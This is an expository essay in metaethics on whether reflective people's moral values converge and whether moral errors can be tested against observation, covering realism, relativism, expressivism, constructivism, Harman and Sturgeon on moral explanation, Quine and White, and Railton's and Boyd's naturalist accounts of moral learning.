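# Do Reflective People's Values Converge, and Can Moral Errors Be Tested?

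## What the question asks and the main positions

Moral convergence is the growth of agreement in people's moral views. Philosophers have argued about it since antiquity, usually by discussing moral disagreement. The Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus observed that people disagree about what is good and bad, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. Some modern philosophers, including Michael Smith, count growing agreement in favour of the view that there are moral truths to find. For example, slavery once had respectable defenders and now has hardly any.

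People often confuse the question of convergence with the question of correction. Convergence is about whether people who reflect well come to share values. Correction is about whether anything in the world, such as an observation or the suffering of people who live under a rule, can show that a moral view is mistaken. A population could reach complete agreement without correcting any mistakes, because one church had silenced everyone else. Correcting a mistake can also reduce agreement. For example, a woman might see for the first time what solitary confinement does to a prisoner, drop a mistaken view about punishment, and end up disagreeing with her neighbours more than before.

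### Three kinds of convergence

Jane thinks eating meat is wrong, and Eric disagrees. The example comes from Folke Tersman's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), a survey of what such disputes imply about the nature of morality. We can use their disagreement to distinguish three things people mean by convergence.

*Actual convergence* would be a change in what Jane and Eric really think that leaves them with the same opinion, whatever the cause. Eric might read about pigs and give up bacon, or Jane might tire of the argument and decide that the matter was never so serious. The change could come from a good argument, a fall in the price of meat substitutes, or a wish for quiet dinners.

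*Idealised convergence* concerns the views they would hold under better conditions. They converge in this sense if they would agree once they both knew every relevant fact about animal minds, farming and nutrition, made no errors in reasoning, and were not influenced by the butcher's shop that Eric's brother owns. This can be true even if they never actually agree. Tersman calls a disagreement "radical" if it would persist in ideal circumstances. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, uses "fundamental" in much the same way, for a dispute that would persist among people who are rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about the non-moral facts.

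Nobody can observe Jane and Eric in that condition, and it is not clear what the condition is. Suppose the disgust Jane felt when she visited a slaughterhouse strongly influenced her view. Some philosophers would remove the disgust as a distortion, while others would leave it in because they think emotions can help people see what matters. Tersman notes that until philosophers settle such points, any confident estimate of how much real disagreement is radical looks premature.

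People's values might also be able to converge on more than one view. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, a forum essay prompted by the problem of which goals to give advanced AI, separates two hypotheses: that some series of arguments would bring everyone to the same place, and that only one such series exists. One series, acceptable to both Jane and Eric at every step, might lead them both to become vegetarians, while another, just as acceptable, might lead them both to eat meat. In that case they could converge, but "the view they would share" would not refer to any one view. This is path dependence, in which the outcome of a process depends on the order of its steps or on arbitrary choices along the way.

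*Convergence on the truth* adds that the shared view is correct. Suppose that the fully informed Jane and Eric both conclude that eating meat is permissible. Some philosophers think they could still both be wrong, so whether eating meat *is* permissible remains a further question. Others think there is no further question. Some discussions also include motivation. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on how good the long-term future might be, asks whether most people with power would reach an accurate view of the good and also care enough to act on it. The second condition is separate because Jane and Eric could correctly conclude that eating meat is wrong and still eat it.

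### What "reflecting well" usually means

The most widely used account of good moral reflection comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls, who called its end point reflective equilibrium. Eric might start out sure that it is wrong to kick a dog for fun and that there is nothing wrong with eating a bacon sandwich. To explain his judgment about the dog, he tries the principle that it is wrong to hurt an animal for a minor pleasure. But that principle also seems to count against the sandwich. He can give up his judgment about the sandwich, narrow the principle (perhaps people owe dogs something as companions that they do not owe to pigs), or look for a fact about pigs or farms that separates the cases. He keeps adjusting his principles and judgments to each other until they fit together.

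Rawls put conditions on the judgments that enter the process. Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that the person should be reasonably well informed, should not be frightened or upset, and should have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. In the "wide" form of the method, which Rawls preferred, Eric also has to weigh rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and any relevant psychology, economics or biology. Ideally he would consider all of them, though Rawls doubted anyone could. Any judgment can be revised, including the one about the dog.

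Jane may start with different judgments and reach a different equilibrium. Rawls accepted that even one person might be able to reach more than one equilibrium, and he described the method as "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths. T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, recommends that people whose equilibria differ find where they diverged and ask which of them chose better at that point. This is sensible advice, but it may only reveal that each is content with their own choice. Formal models of the process can help estimate how often this would happen.

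### The main positions

**Moral realists** hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of a diamond worth $1000. The diamond would be made of carbon even if everybody believed otherwise, but it would be worth less if everybody thought it was. Realists think the wrongness of slavery, like the diamond's composition, doesn't depend on what people believe.

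Realists differ about what sort of facts moral facts are. Naturalists think they are part of the world that science studies. A utilitarian, for example, might identify what is right with what produces happiness. Non-naturalists, most famously G. E. Moore, reply that someone can know that a thing is pleasant, or has any other natural property, and still sensibly ask whether it is good. Moore inferred that goodness is a different kind of property. This inference is open to doubt, since people could also sensibly ask whether water was H2O before chemists discovered that it is.

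Sayre-McCord (1986), in *The Many Moral Realisms*, defines moral realism more broadly, requiring only that moral claims, taken literally, are true or false and that some of them are true. He doesn't require moral facts to be independent of minds, because psychological facts depend on minds and one can surely be a realist about psychology. The stricter definition is more useful for discussing moral error because it preserves the possibility that everyone is wrong at once. It also classifies constructivism as anti-realist, which Sayre-McCord's definition would not.

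**Moral relativists** hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of a person or group. "Polygamy is wrong" may be true relative to one society and false relative to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes this from the empirical claim that societies disagree deeply about morals, which a realist can accept. Relativism has trouble explaining what Jane and Eric are arguing about, because if each reports only what his or her own standards forbid, both can be right. Some relativists answer that the quarrel is a clash of attitudes. A relativist need not be an anti-realist, because someone could believe that different duties bind different castes and that this is a fact about the universe.

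**Error theorists** think that moral claims aim to state facts but that none of them is true. Their view of morality is roughly like an atheist's view of religion. The atheist thinks that a believer who says God loves us is trying to say something true, but that nothing in the world makes it true. J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, said the same about claims that something is morally wrong.

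**Expressivists** deny that moral claims describe facts. A. J. Ayer compared saying "stealing money is wrong" to saying "stealing money!" in a tone of disapproval. Allan Gibbard later treated moral judgments as expressing the acceptance of norms and, in a subsequent book, something close to plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* discusses his work at length. Simon Blackburn has tried to show that expressivists can still talk of moral truth and moral mistakes, a project he calls quasi-realism. On these accounts, Jane and Eric's disagreement is somewhat like that of two people who must cook one dinner but want different dishes.

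**Constructivists** hold that moral truth is whatever follows from a certain standpoint or procedure of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes their disagreement over whether this leads everyone to the same moral principles. Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, argues that anyone who values anything treats her own rational choice as a source of value, and that consistency obliges her to value the same capacity in other people. She concludes that proper reflection leads everyone to the same moral principles. Sharon Street, who follows Hume, thinks that a person's reasons for action depend on the values she happens to start with. Her example is an ideally coherent Caligula who wants above all to maximise suffering. On her account, he has made no error of reasoning and has reason to torture people.

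### Why the positions do not settle the answers

Whether someone is a moral realist does not determine whether they expect people's values to converge. The forum essay on moral epistemology gives two examples. An anti-realist Kantian and a naturalist realist can agree that all humans would arrive at the same ideals after the right kind of reflection, and differ only over whether those ideals are an independent truth. An anti-realist Humean and a non-naturalist realist can agree that human values are too far apart ever to converge, while the realist adds that one set is nevertheless correct.

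These pairings have exceptions. Derek Parfit was a non-naturalist but was hopeful about agreement. He argued that people have pursued moral reasoning free of religion for only a short time, so it is too early to draw conclusions from the lack of consensus. A naturalist may think that moral facts are very complicated empirical facts, and expect disputes about them to drag on as disputes in difficult sciences do.

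| Position | What would make a moral claim true | Can a whole society be mistaken? | Should reflective people agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | Facts of the kind science studies | Yes | Often expected, if the facts are within reach |
| Non-naturalist realism | Moral facts of a separate kind | Yes | Left open |
| Relativism | The standards of a person or group | Not in its basic standards; yes in applying them | Only where they share standards |
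| Error theory | Nothing does | Yes, wherever it makes moral claims | Left open |
| Expressivism | No independent fact; the claim expresses an attitude or plan | One can say so, as a judgment of one's own | Only if attitudes line up |
| Kantian constructivism | What any rational agent must accept | Yes, through faulty reasoning | Yes |
| Humean constructivism | What follows from a person's own values | Yes, by its members' own values | Only if their starting values are close enough |

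These positions also do not determine whether moral errors can be corrected. Realism could be true without anyone ever discovering a moral mistake. If moral facts are objective in the sense that everybody could be wrong about them, then nobody is guaranteed access to them. An anti-realist can still find errors to correct. Street's Caligula has no reason to be kind, but he can be wrong about which policy would cause the most misery, and a less coherent tyrant could be wrong about what he most values.

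Still, the independence is only partial, because many philosophers accept a principle that ties truth to agreement. David Wiggins wrote, "If X is true, then X will under favourable circumstances command convergence." Anyone who accepts this for morality, and who believes that some moral disagreements are radical, has an argument that no moral truth settles them. Hassan states the general form as the thesis that if there are fundamental moral disagreements, moral realism is false. A realist can avoid this conclusion by holding that some moral facts are unknowable. Few want to say that all of them are, a position Russ Shafer-Landau considers coherent but with "about zero appeal". Constructivists of Korsgaard's kind don't face this choice, because they equate moral truth with the verdict of ideal reflection. On their view, idealised convergence would be convergence on the truth by definition.

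### The chain of reasoning

The hopeful view holds that testing moral errors leads values to converge, because bad moral views have bad effects, and people who notice these effects revise their views and come to agree. For example, people who think the pain of pigs does not matter build crowded sheds. Visitors see the conditions inside, some of them change their minds, and in time people who disagreed about pigs come to share the same view.

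The first link is the claim that bad views have bad effects, and the objection to it comes from Mackie and Gilbert Harman. Feed prices, farmers' beliefs and animals' nerves seem to explain everything that happens in the sheds, without any need to mention the *wrongness* of the farmers' view. Nicholas Sturgeon answered that people regularly and reasonably explain events by moral facts, as when they attribute Hitler's actions to his depravity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) treats this exchange as one about evidence, since experience can hardly support belief in moral facts if they explain nothing that anyone experiences.

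Noticing can fail in two ways. First, Eric may see that the pigs suffer but deny that this counts against anything. Hume argued that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone, and relativists will add that effects are bad only by somebody's standards. Second, people with something to lose may not look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* lists personal bias and the influence of an ideology among the distorting factors. It also reports the complaint of feminist and Marxist critics that prevailing standards of knowledge hide what women and workers know about their own treatment. These critics accept that moral error exists but doubt that those who commit it are well placed to find it.

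Bad consequences do not automatically require people to revise a moral view either. Two people can agree that capital punishment deters nobody and still disagree about whether it is ever justified, because one of them thinks it fits certain crimes regardless of its effects. Bad consequences cannot refute that view because it never rested on consequences. Other views do make predictions, but only with auxiliary assumptions, the further claims needed before a principle implies anything observable. If a prediction fails, Eric can reject one of these assumptions and keep his principle, for example by blaming the management of one farm.

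Relativists and Humean constructivists attack the last link. They argue that each person may revise conscientiously and move only towards a more coherent version of their starting view. Defenders of convergence reply with defusing explanations, which trace moral disagreement to factual ignorance, bias or bad reasoning rather than to different basic values. Polygamy is a possible case, since two societies may share their deepest principles but reach opposite verdicts because they live in different conditions. How many disputes can be explained this way is largely an empirical question.

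Even if every link holds, someone can accept the agreement and deny that it reveals an independent moral truth. Expressivists can describe it as people coming to share attitudes. Debunkers could attribute it to a cause unconnected with truth, such as sentiments that evolved because they helped our ancestors cooperate. Mackie, who argued against objective values from the variety of moral codes, thought that such codes reflect the ways of life people already have. His view could also explain agreement, since ways of life can become more alike.

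## Testing moral claims against observation

In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), the American philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that people cannot test moral principles against observation as physicists test theirs. He accepted that people make moral observations, in the sense that they see something happen and immediately think "that's wrong". But in his view, these observations are not evidence of moral facts, because moral facts do nothing to explain why people make them.

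### Harman's two observers

A Harvard University (2022) handout describes two cases that Harman compared. A physicist looks into a cloud chamber, a sealed box of vapour in which charged particles leave visible trails. She sees a trail and thinks, "That's a proton." A pedestrian turns a corner, sees some young hoodlums pour petrol over a cat and set it on fire, and thinks, "That's wrong."

According to notes from Pomona College, the physicist needs theories about atoms and cloud chambers to make her observation, and the pedestrian needs ideas about animals, pain and morality to make his. Without them, she would see only a white streak and he would see only a fire. All observation depends on theory, so Harman is not objecting that moral observation does.

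The two cases differ in what explains each thought. A proton crossed the chamber and droplets formed along its path. The physicist saw them, and her training led her to think that a proton had passed. The proton is part of the best explanation of her thought, so her thought is evidence of a proton. The pedestrian had his thought because he saw the cat burning and had been raised to hate cruelty. Harman thinks this explanation is complete. Adding that it really *is* wrong to burn the cat would explain nothing further, so the pedestrian's thought is no evidence that it is wrong.

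As MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* points out, Harman has to show that explanations with moral facts are never *better* than their rivals. Showing that a rival exists is not enough, because with some ingenuity one could also explain the physicist's thought without protons, perhaps by supposing that a colleague had tampered with the chamber. Harman did not conclude that there are no moral facts. According to *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin* (Cline, 2015), he met his own challenge by identifying moral facts with natural facts that do explain things, and combined this with a form of relativism.

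### A moral prediction that fails

One argument that moral principles are untestable is that they predict nothing. For example, "Breaking promises for gain is wrong" does not imply that anybody will keep a promise. The American moral realists Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink reply that scientific principles predict nothing on their own either, a point the French physicist Pierre Duhem had already made about physics.

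*A Critique of Assimilative Moral Realism* (Yasenchuk, 1995) uses Newton's theory of gravitation to illustrate how a theory is tested together with other assumptions. The theory is compatible with almost any motion, including that of a rocket. To predict the path of Venus, an astronomer must add assumptions, such as that only gravity acts on Venus and the Sun and that both are in a vacuum. If Venus strays from the predicted path, the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the failure alone does not show which. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory, supposed that there was an unknown planet, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed, they looked for another planet, but there was none, and Einstein's theory eventually replaced Newton's.

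A moral test can have the same form. Suppose Ann has promised to sell her old car to a neighbour for $3,000, and a stranger then offers her $3,600. Consider four claims:

1. Breaking a promise for personal gain is wrong.
2. Ann never knowingly does wrong.
3. If breaking a promise for personal gain is wrong, Ann knows that it is.
4. Selling to the stranger would be breaking a promise for personal gain, and Ann realises this.

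The first is the principle under test and the others are auxiliary assumptions. Together they imply that Ann will not sell the car to the stranger, but she does.

At least one of the four claims must be false. Perhaps the principle is too strict, and a promise about a used car does not bind anyone who gets a better offer. Perhaps Ann is less scrupulous than people thought, or scrupulous but with a blind spot about business. Or perhaps the neighbour had told her he no longer wanted the car, in which case she broke no promise. Logic alone can't show which claim to give up, but further evidence, such as the neighbour's own account, can help.

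Evidence about Ann's character can also help, provided it does not depend on the principle under test. For example, she may have spent years returning excess change and admitting expensive mistakes. Her record of keeping promises would not count. When Brink predicts that a woman called Zenobia will keep a burdensome promise because she is a good person, he likewise leaves her record with promises out of his evidence that she is good.

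Probabilities make the choice clearer. On the Bayesian account of evidence, an observation supports a claim if it makes the claim more probable, even slightly (Ballivian 2020, *Can Moral Beliefs be Supported by Observation?*). Suppose Jane is 80% confident of the principle about promises and Eric is 99% confident of it. Both are 90% confident that the assumptions about Ann are all true, and think these have no bearing on whether the principle is true. They agree that Ann would never sell to the stranger if the principle and the assumptions were all true, and that the chance of a sale would otherwise be the same no matter which of them were false. If Ann does sell, their confidence should change as follows. The last column supposes that two more people, whom they trust as much as Ann and judge separately, do the same thing.

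| | Before | After Ann's sale | After three such sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane: the principle | 80% | 29% | Under 1% |
| Eric: the principle | 99% | 91% | 9% |
| Jane: the assumptions about Ann | 90% | 64% | 90% |
| Eric: the assumptions about Ann | 90% | 8% | 82% |

After one sale, Jane doubts the principle and Eric doubts Ann. Both reasoned correctly from the same observation, yet they disagree more than before. After three sales they nearly agree, because to keep the principle Eric would now have to believe he was wrong about three people. But they converge only because they trust the same people for reasons unrelated to promises. If Eric refused to count anyone who broke a promise as good, no number of sales would change his mind. And if the three sellers had all picked up the same bad habit from the same employer, Jane and Eric might agree on a mistaken conclusion.

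### Whether wrongness explains anything

Successful predictions raise a different problem. If Ann had kept her promise, it might have been because her parents raised her to think promises are sacred. That would explain her conduct whether or not her parents were right. Yasenchuk makes this objection to Brink's example and argues that an observation confirms a theory only if the theory is part of the best explanation of it. If so, moral tests depend on whether moral facts explain anything, and Harman denied that they do.

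Sturgeon proposed a test of whether an assumption is relevant to explaining an event. The test is to suppose the assumption had been false, then ask whether the event would still have happened and whether people could have explained it just as well. If both are true, the assumption is irrelevant. By this test, the colour of a driver's socks is irrelevant to a crash, while ice on the road is usually relevant.

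Sturgeon's best-known example is Hitler's moral depravity. If Hitler had not been depraved, Sturgeon argues, he would have lacked the racism, paranoia and self-aggrandisement that led him to order the extermination of the Jews. He would not have given the order, and people would probably not have judged him depraved. So Hitler's depravity is relevant both to what he did and to what people think of him. Similar reasoning applies to the cat. Acts cannot differ in whether they are wrong without differing in some other way, so if the hoodlums had done nothing wrong, they would have done something else, such as stroke the cat, and the pedestrian would not have thought "that's wrong".

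Some moral judgments fail this test. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout describes a hypothetical observer who hates children and assumes that any children having fun are up to no good. He would have condemned them whatever they were doing, so the wrongness of what they did does not explain his opinion. Even someone who doubts that there are moral facts can use this test to find out which moral judgments depend on what people do and which depend only on who they are.

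Harman could say that Sturgeon has imagined the wrong change. If the petrol, the fire and the cat's pain were exactly the same, but the act were not wrong, the pedestrian would still think it was. Sturgeon accepts this, but says that the same holds in physics. If the trail and the physicist's training were the same, but her theory were badly mistaken and there were no proton, she would still think "that's a proton".

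The two cases are less alike than Sturgeon suggests. If there was no proton, something else must have made the trail, and the physicist can look for it. But everything that happened in the street would still have a cause even if burning the cat was not wrong.

### The objection that other facts do all the work

According to Pomona College's notes on Sturgeon, *Reply to Harman* (2021), Sturgeon foresaw a version of this objection, on which Hitler's beliefs and desires explain his actions and calling his mind depraved adds nothing to the explanation. Sturgeon answers that having those beliefs and desires is what made Hitler depraved, so the moral and psychological explanations are compatible.

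The objection can take a more general form. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of Charles, who believes that Alice is good because she kept her word when it was hard. If her keeping her word explains his belief, her goodness seems to have nothing left to explain. Every moral belief will have some such non-moral explanation. Moral facts, even if they exist, would then do nothing to cause our moral beliefs, just as the whistle on a steam engine does nothing to move the train.

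Sturgeon replies that this argument would rule out too many explanations. If a man drops a hot pan because his hand hurts, events in his nerves also explain the movement, but it would be odd to conclude that the pain had nothing to do with it. The same reasoning would imply that DNA explains nothing, since the particles that compose it already explain its effects. I think this reply defeats the general argument, but it does not show that any particular moral explanation is a good one.

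One proposed moral explanation is that honesty engenders trust. Brian Leiter, a critic of moral explanations, thinks *perceived* honesty explains trust better, and the fact that people trust swindlers with kind faces supports his view. A realist can answer that people who seem honest for thirty years usually seem so because they are. Cline accepts that explanations like this one may be true but questions whether they are moral. "Honest", "kind" and "oppressive" describe people and institutions as well as praising or condemning them. On Pekka Väyrynen's theory, which Cline acknowledges is controversial, the praise is not part of what "honest" means but comes from what speakers take for granted about honesty. If that is right, honesty can explain trust without goodness explaining anything. Realists would then have to rely on examples such as "Mother Teresa's goodness won her a Nobel Prize",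 where the committee's admiration for her work is an obvious alternative explanation.

Psychologists keep the concept of pain partly because it supports generalisations that would be hard to state in terms of nerves. Sayre-McCord thinks that moral concepts also pick out patterns we would miss if we used other terms, and Peter Railton and Richard Boyd have developed naturalist theories in which moral facts have causal effects. Even if these arguments succeed, they may not establish realism. Neil Sinclair argues that expressivists can also accept moral explanations by treating them as "programme explanations". For example, a glass breaks because it is fragile. Its fragility ensures that it has some structure that will give way, but does not itself push the molecules apart. Injustice might similarly explain a revolution by ensuring that there is some misery for people to revolt against. *The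 Explanationist Argument For Moral Realism* notes that Sturgeon himself claimed only a presumption in favour of realism.

The dispute may also be avoidable. McGrath (2021), in *Moral Confirmation vs. Moral Explanation*, denies that a claim must explain an observation to be supported by it. A falling barometer is evidence that a storm is coming, although the storm does not cause the fall. If she is right, Ann's conduct could be evidence about promises even if moral facts never cause anything.

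### Whether the test only checks consistency

A more serious objection to the test is that its auxiliary assumptions are moral. "Ann never knowingly does wrong" is a claim about right and wrong. The failed prediction seems to show only that some moral beliefs are inconsistent, and people can make their beliefs consistent while all of them remain false.

Suppose a member of a feuding clan believes that decent men avenge insults and that his cousin Karl is decent. Karl then shakes hands with someone who has insulted him, and the clansman concludes that Karl is a coward. He has used the same method as the people who lost faith in Ann, and nothing in that method shows that the mistake is in his code rather than in his earlier opinion of Karl.

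Still, the test does more than check consistency. The clansman's beliefs were consistent until Karl held out his hand, and thinking harder at home could not have revealed the conflict. If he admired Karl more than anyone else he knew, he might have decided that forgiveness had some merit.

In *Sturgeon's Defence of Moral Realism*, Jobe (1990) objected that the method works equally well on nonsense. Suppose that the Absolute smiles on anyone who is happy on a Sunday, and that anyone on whom it smiles will be happy the next day. If Jones is happy on Sunday and miserable on Monday, we must reject at least one of these claims, but we have learned nothing about the Absolute. Yasenchuk replies that the example would count equally against scientific testing, and that real nonsense cannot appear in a valid argument. His second reply is not quite enough, because one could replace the nonsense with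 a meaningful claim that nobody has any reason to believe. The example does show that deriving a prediction is not enough, because the auxiliary assumptions also need their own support.

Astronomers can get that support without assuming a theory of gravity, by using telescopes to search for other bodies near Venus and spectrographs to look for stray matter. Evidence that Ann is good is harder to separate from ethics. Her returning a lost wallet counts as evidence only if good people return lost wallets, which is another moral claim. Strictly, this is enough for the test, since a belief about wallets can be independent of a belief about promises. But someone who doubted all moral claims at once would have none to use as support.

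Some moral theories do not meet even the weaker requirement. Sturgeon's own example combines a utilitarian principle, that an act is wrong if and only if some alternative would have produced a greater balance of pleasure over pain, with the assumption that deliberately killing a human being is always wrong. Together they imply a claim about the world, that deliberate killing always produces a worse balance than some alternative. Yasenchuk points out that people who think *only* pleasure and pain matter could not use this test, because they have no separate reason to think that killing is always wrong. If they found a killing that maximised pleasure, they would conclude that it was permissible. Brink could reply that a judgment like the one about killing has some credibility of its own when people make it calmly and impartially. The hedonist would then have to explain why this judgment deserves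 more trust than the theory.

### Quine and the missing checkpoints

Physics also tests claims with the help of other physical claims, but people with different theories can all accept a dial reading. The remaining question is whether ethics has anything similar. The American philosopher W. V. Quine thought that it does not. In *On the Nature of Moral Values* (1978), he regretted the "methodological infirmity of ethics as compared with science". A scientist can predict an event and then observe whether it happens. People can observe a moral act as well, but they can judge it only by their moral standards. Tersman (1998), in *Quine on Ethics*, explains that this led Quine to deny that moral judgments are true or false.

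Quine was famous for holding that beliefs are tested against experience together, as a web. His colleague Morton White was surprised that he left moral beliefs out, and saw no reason to do so. Robert Sinclair (2011), in *Morton White's Moral Pragmatism*, describes White's main example. A woman who has had an abortion believes that taking a human life is wrong and that a living fetus is a human being. It follows that she has done wrong, but she feels that she has not. White thinks she may respond as a chemist would if litmus paper turned an unexpected colour. She can give up the moral principle, the claim about fetuses, or even, in theory, part of her logic. On his view, her feeling is an experience that tests the whole set of beliefs. Hutton (2025) defends a related position, Moral Empiricism, on which familiar emotions can justify ethical beliefs.

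Quine answered White in 1986 with his notion of an observation sentence, such as "It's raining", which everyone who speaks the language will accept or reject in the same circumstances, with little need for other information. People who see someone steal a wreath might all say "That's outrageous", but that judgment can also depend on what they already know. A bonus for a company director might outrage only those who had heard that the company was cutting pensions. Quine concluded that moral sentences lack the fixed connection with what people see and hear that lets scientists check claims against shared observations.

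White replied that Quine had admitted that some sentences are more observational than others. Physicists will say "that's green" because of an instrument reading that means nothing to most people. If agreement among *most* speakers is enough, White argued, "that's outrageous" can count as observational too. Sinclair partly agrees with White. He thinks feelings of obligation depend too heavily on a person's other beliefs to be observations, but that some moral sentences are close enough to what people see to serve as observations.

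I think White shows that moral beliefs can meet resistance from experience, but not that the resistance comes from moral facts. A woman who grew up in a different church might have felt guilty after the same abortion, and Harman would explain both feelings by upbringing. Wide agreement does not remove the difficulty. A white crowd in Mississippi in 1920 might have immediately called it outrageous for a black man to hold a white woman's hand, and that judgment would count as an observation by White's relaxed standard.

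Owen Flanagan, another critic of Quine, looked for moral evidence in action instead of feeling. People who act on a moral code see the results, which the code does not control. He concluded that ethics is no more infirm than science. For example, a strict code of honour could leave many of a village's women widowed. But Quine's own picture of a web of beliefs implies that one bad result does not refute any single rule, and a villager who cares more about honour than survival may not think the result is bad.

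### What Ted can learn

In one of McGrath's examples, Ted believes that same-sex relationships are wrong, and then discovers that Fred, a colleague he considers a good person, is in one. McGrath thinks it can be reasonable for Ted to become less confident in this belief. Phillips (2020), in a review of her book *Moral Knowledge*, agrees, but notes that a bare description of such a case does not determine what to revise, since Ted might instead think less of Fred.

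Wilkinson (2021), in another review of *Moral Knowledge*, also thinks Ted has a reason to change his mind, but says he is really deferring to Fred. By being in the relationship, Fred shows that he thinks it acceptable, much as if he had said so. This seems right, and it applies to Ann as well, since her case relied on the assumption that if breaking a promise for personal gain is wrong, she knows it is. This limits the test, because Ted can correct his view this way only if someone has already reached the right view by another route.

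In a second example, which Ballivian describes, Ted disapproves of interracial marriage and therefore expects more of it to harm both the couples and society. This prediction does not depend on deferring to anyone. If the couples are as happy as other couples and society carries on as before, Ted has some reason to doubt his moral belief. He can keep the belief by deciding that such marriages are wrong for a reason unrelated to harm, but he did not think so before and would need to find that reason.

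Tests of this kind are less help with the most basic moral claims, such as the claim, which Phillips mentions, that causing pain is a reason against an action. Ted can learn from Fred's reaction that a remark hurt, and perhaps that it hurt more than he would have guessed. But if Ted did not already think that Fred's pain mattered, seeing more of it would not give him a failed prediction.

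## How harm to people's interests can change moral rules

Fred can complain, refuse to co-operate, or join others in his position and make trouble until the rules change, even if Ted never cares about Fred's pain or sees why the rules should change. In *Moral Realism* (1986), the American philosopher Peter Railton built a theory of moral learning around this possibility, starting with a man who is wrong about what is good for him.

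### Lonnie and the milk

Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels miserable, and craves a glass of milk because it reminds him of home. But he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, while clear fluids would help.

Railton defines what is good for Lonnie by imagining "Lonnie-Plus", who knows everything about Lonnie's body, character and surroundings and makes no mistakes about how to achieve his ends. Something is good for Lonnie if Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want it, if he were about to take Lonnie's place. Lonnie-Plus's wants for himself don't count. For example, he has no use for a guidebook because he already knows what is in it, but Lonnie might need one.

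Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so drinking them is in Lonnie's *objective interest*. Lonnie-Plus's wishes only reveal this interest. It exists because of the state of Lonnie's body, his tastes and the drinks he can get, none of which depends on what anybody thinks is good for him.

Such facts can also affect what Lonnie wants. He drinks the milk and feels worse. He then buys a bottle of 7-Up because it is familiar, drinks several more before bed, and feels much better by morning. On later trips he looks for 7-Up or something like it when he is ill, and eventually he simply wants clear drinks. He may never find out that he was dehydrated, and he may think the brand brings him luck. Even so, his wants have moved closer to his interests, partly because of what those interests are.

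This kind of learning works well for thirst, where the results come quickly, but badly for smoking, where they may take thirty years. Railton admits that people can live a normal life without ever recognising some of their most fundamental interests. Culture can pass on what earlier generations learned, but it can also teach people to want things that are bad for them. He therefore expects agreement about what is desirable mainly where people are alike and trial and error works, as with basic needs, and his theory does not imply that everyone should want the same career.

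### From neglected interests to new rules

Railton defines an arrangement as morally right if fully informed people, reasoning well about means and ends, would approve of it while counting equally the interests of everyone it might affect. He calls this "social rationality". Rightness so defined depends on consequences, but not on happiness alone. To compare two people's interests, we ask whether it would matter more to be the first person and have her needs met or to be the second and have his met. Railton assumes fully informed people would give fairly similar answers.

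Suppose a mill pours dye into a river, and families downstream fish for a living. Cleaning the waste would cost the mill much less than the families lose because of the dye. By this definition, the dumping is wrong even if everyone in the town, including the families, thinks the mill has every right to the river.

Railton expects trouble anyway. The families grow poorer, lose heart and stop listening to the mayor. This can happen before anyone calls the dumping unjust, and may help explain why people later do. Then the discontent comes into the open, perhaps because the families start to meet, the police lose control, or a neighbouring town wins a similar fight. The families and their allies demand that the town take their interests into account. If they succeed, the mill cleans its waste, and the next generation grows up thinking it is wrong to poison other people's water. The town may have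 learned something without understanding how, as Lonnie did.

According to Railton, historians commonly find that long-suffering groups often act only when somebody takes away a customary right, and that they want the old arrangement back. So protesters need not want a new morality, even when the outcome gives their interests more weight than before. Railton's examples of successful pressure include revolts against feudal estates and campaigns for the vote and for collective bargaining.

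He thinks that three broad tendencies in history fit the theory:

- **Generality.** Moral concern has spread from the family band to the tribe, the nation and, at least in what people say, the whole species.
- **Humanisation.** People now connect morality less with gods, honour or cosmic order and more with effects on human beings.
- **Patterns of variation.** Rules against violence, theft and promise-breaking tend to develop early, because almost anyone can be a victim and almost anyone can do harm. Rules about slavery, caste and the treatment of women lag behind, because the people who benefit from the old rules have little to fear from those who suffer.

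The third tendency is the best evidence, because it implies which rules should improve first. The growth of states and the decline of religion are obvious rival explanations for the other two. Railton called his history "sketchy, one-sided, simple-minded". He also conceded that it is too coarse to distinguish his definition of rightness from close rivals, such as one that gives extra weight to fair distribution. So two people could both accept his account of the past and still disagree about whether to help the worst-off first.

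### Learning what people need

Railton says little about what people's interests are. Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, thinks that human beings need food and medical care, but also friendship, co-operation, art, recreation and some control over their own lives. In moderation, these goods support each other. For example, someone with friends is likely to cope better with an illness, and a healthy person finds it easier to keep her friends. Mutual respect, democracy and access to education help these goods to keep supporting each other.

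Boyd defines moral goodness as this whole cluster, including whatever holds it together. Actions and policies are good to the extent that they promote the cluster. He compares goodness to health, which no single measurement defines. If one man has bad lungs and another has a bad heart, there may be no fact about which of them is healthier. Boyd expects some moral questions to have no definite answer for the same reason. He thinks people who agreed about all the non-moral facts would agree about nearly all the moral issues of ordinary life, but that some of the strange cases philosophers invent would remain unsettled.

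People discover what belongs in the cluster partly by living under different arrangements. Boyd thinks that nobody could explore the human need for art until some people had leisure, or understand what democracy contributes until the first limited democracies existed. He argues that people could not see how morally peculiar slavery was until then.

These "experiments" are hard to interpret because nobody can rerun history with only one thing changed. When Boyd wrote the paper in 1982, he thought socialist societies were beginning to supply the data needed to judge what equality contributes to human good. Nine years later the Soviet Union collapsed. Critics could blame the collapse on its economic ideals, while sympathisers could blame dictatorship or the arms race.

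Goods can also support each other for one group at another's expense. Slave labour gave some Athenian citizens the leisure for politics and the theatre. Boyd would not call that arrangement good, because the needs of slaves count too. But that judgment depends on deciding whose needs count, and the success of Athenian theatre could not have shown that slaves' needs do.

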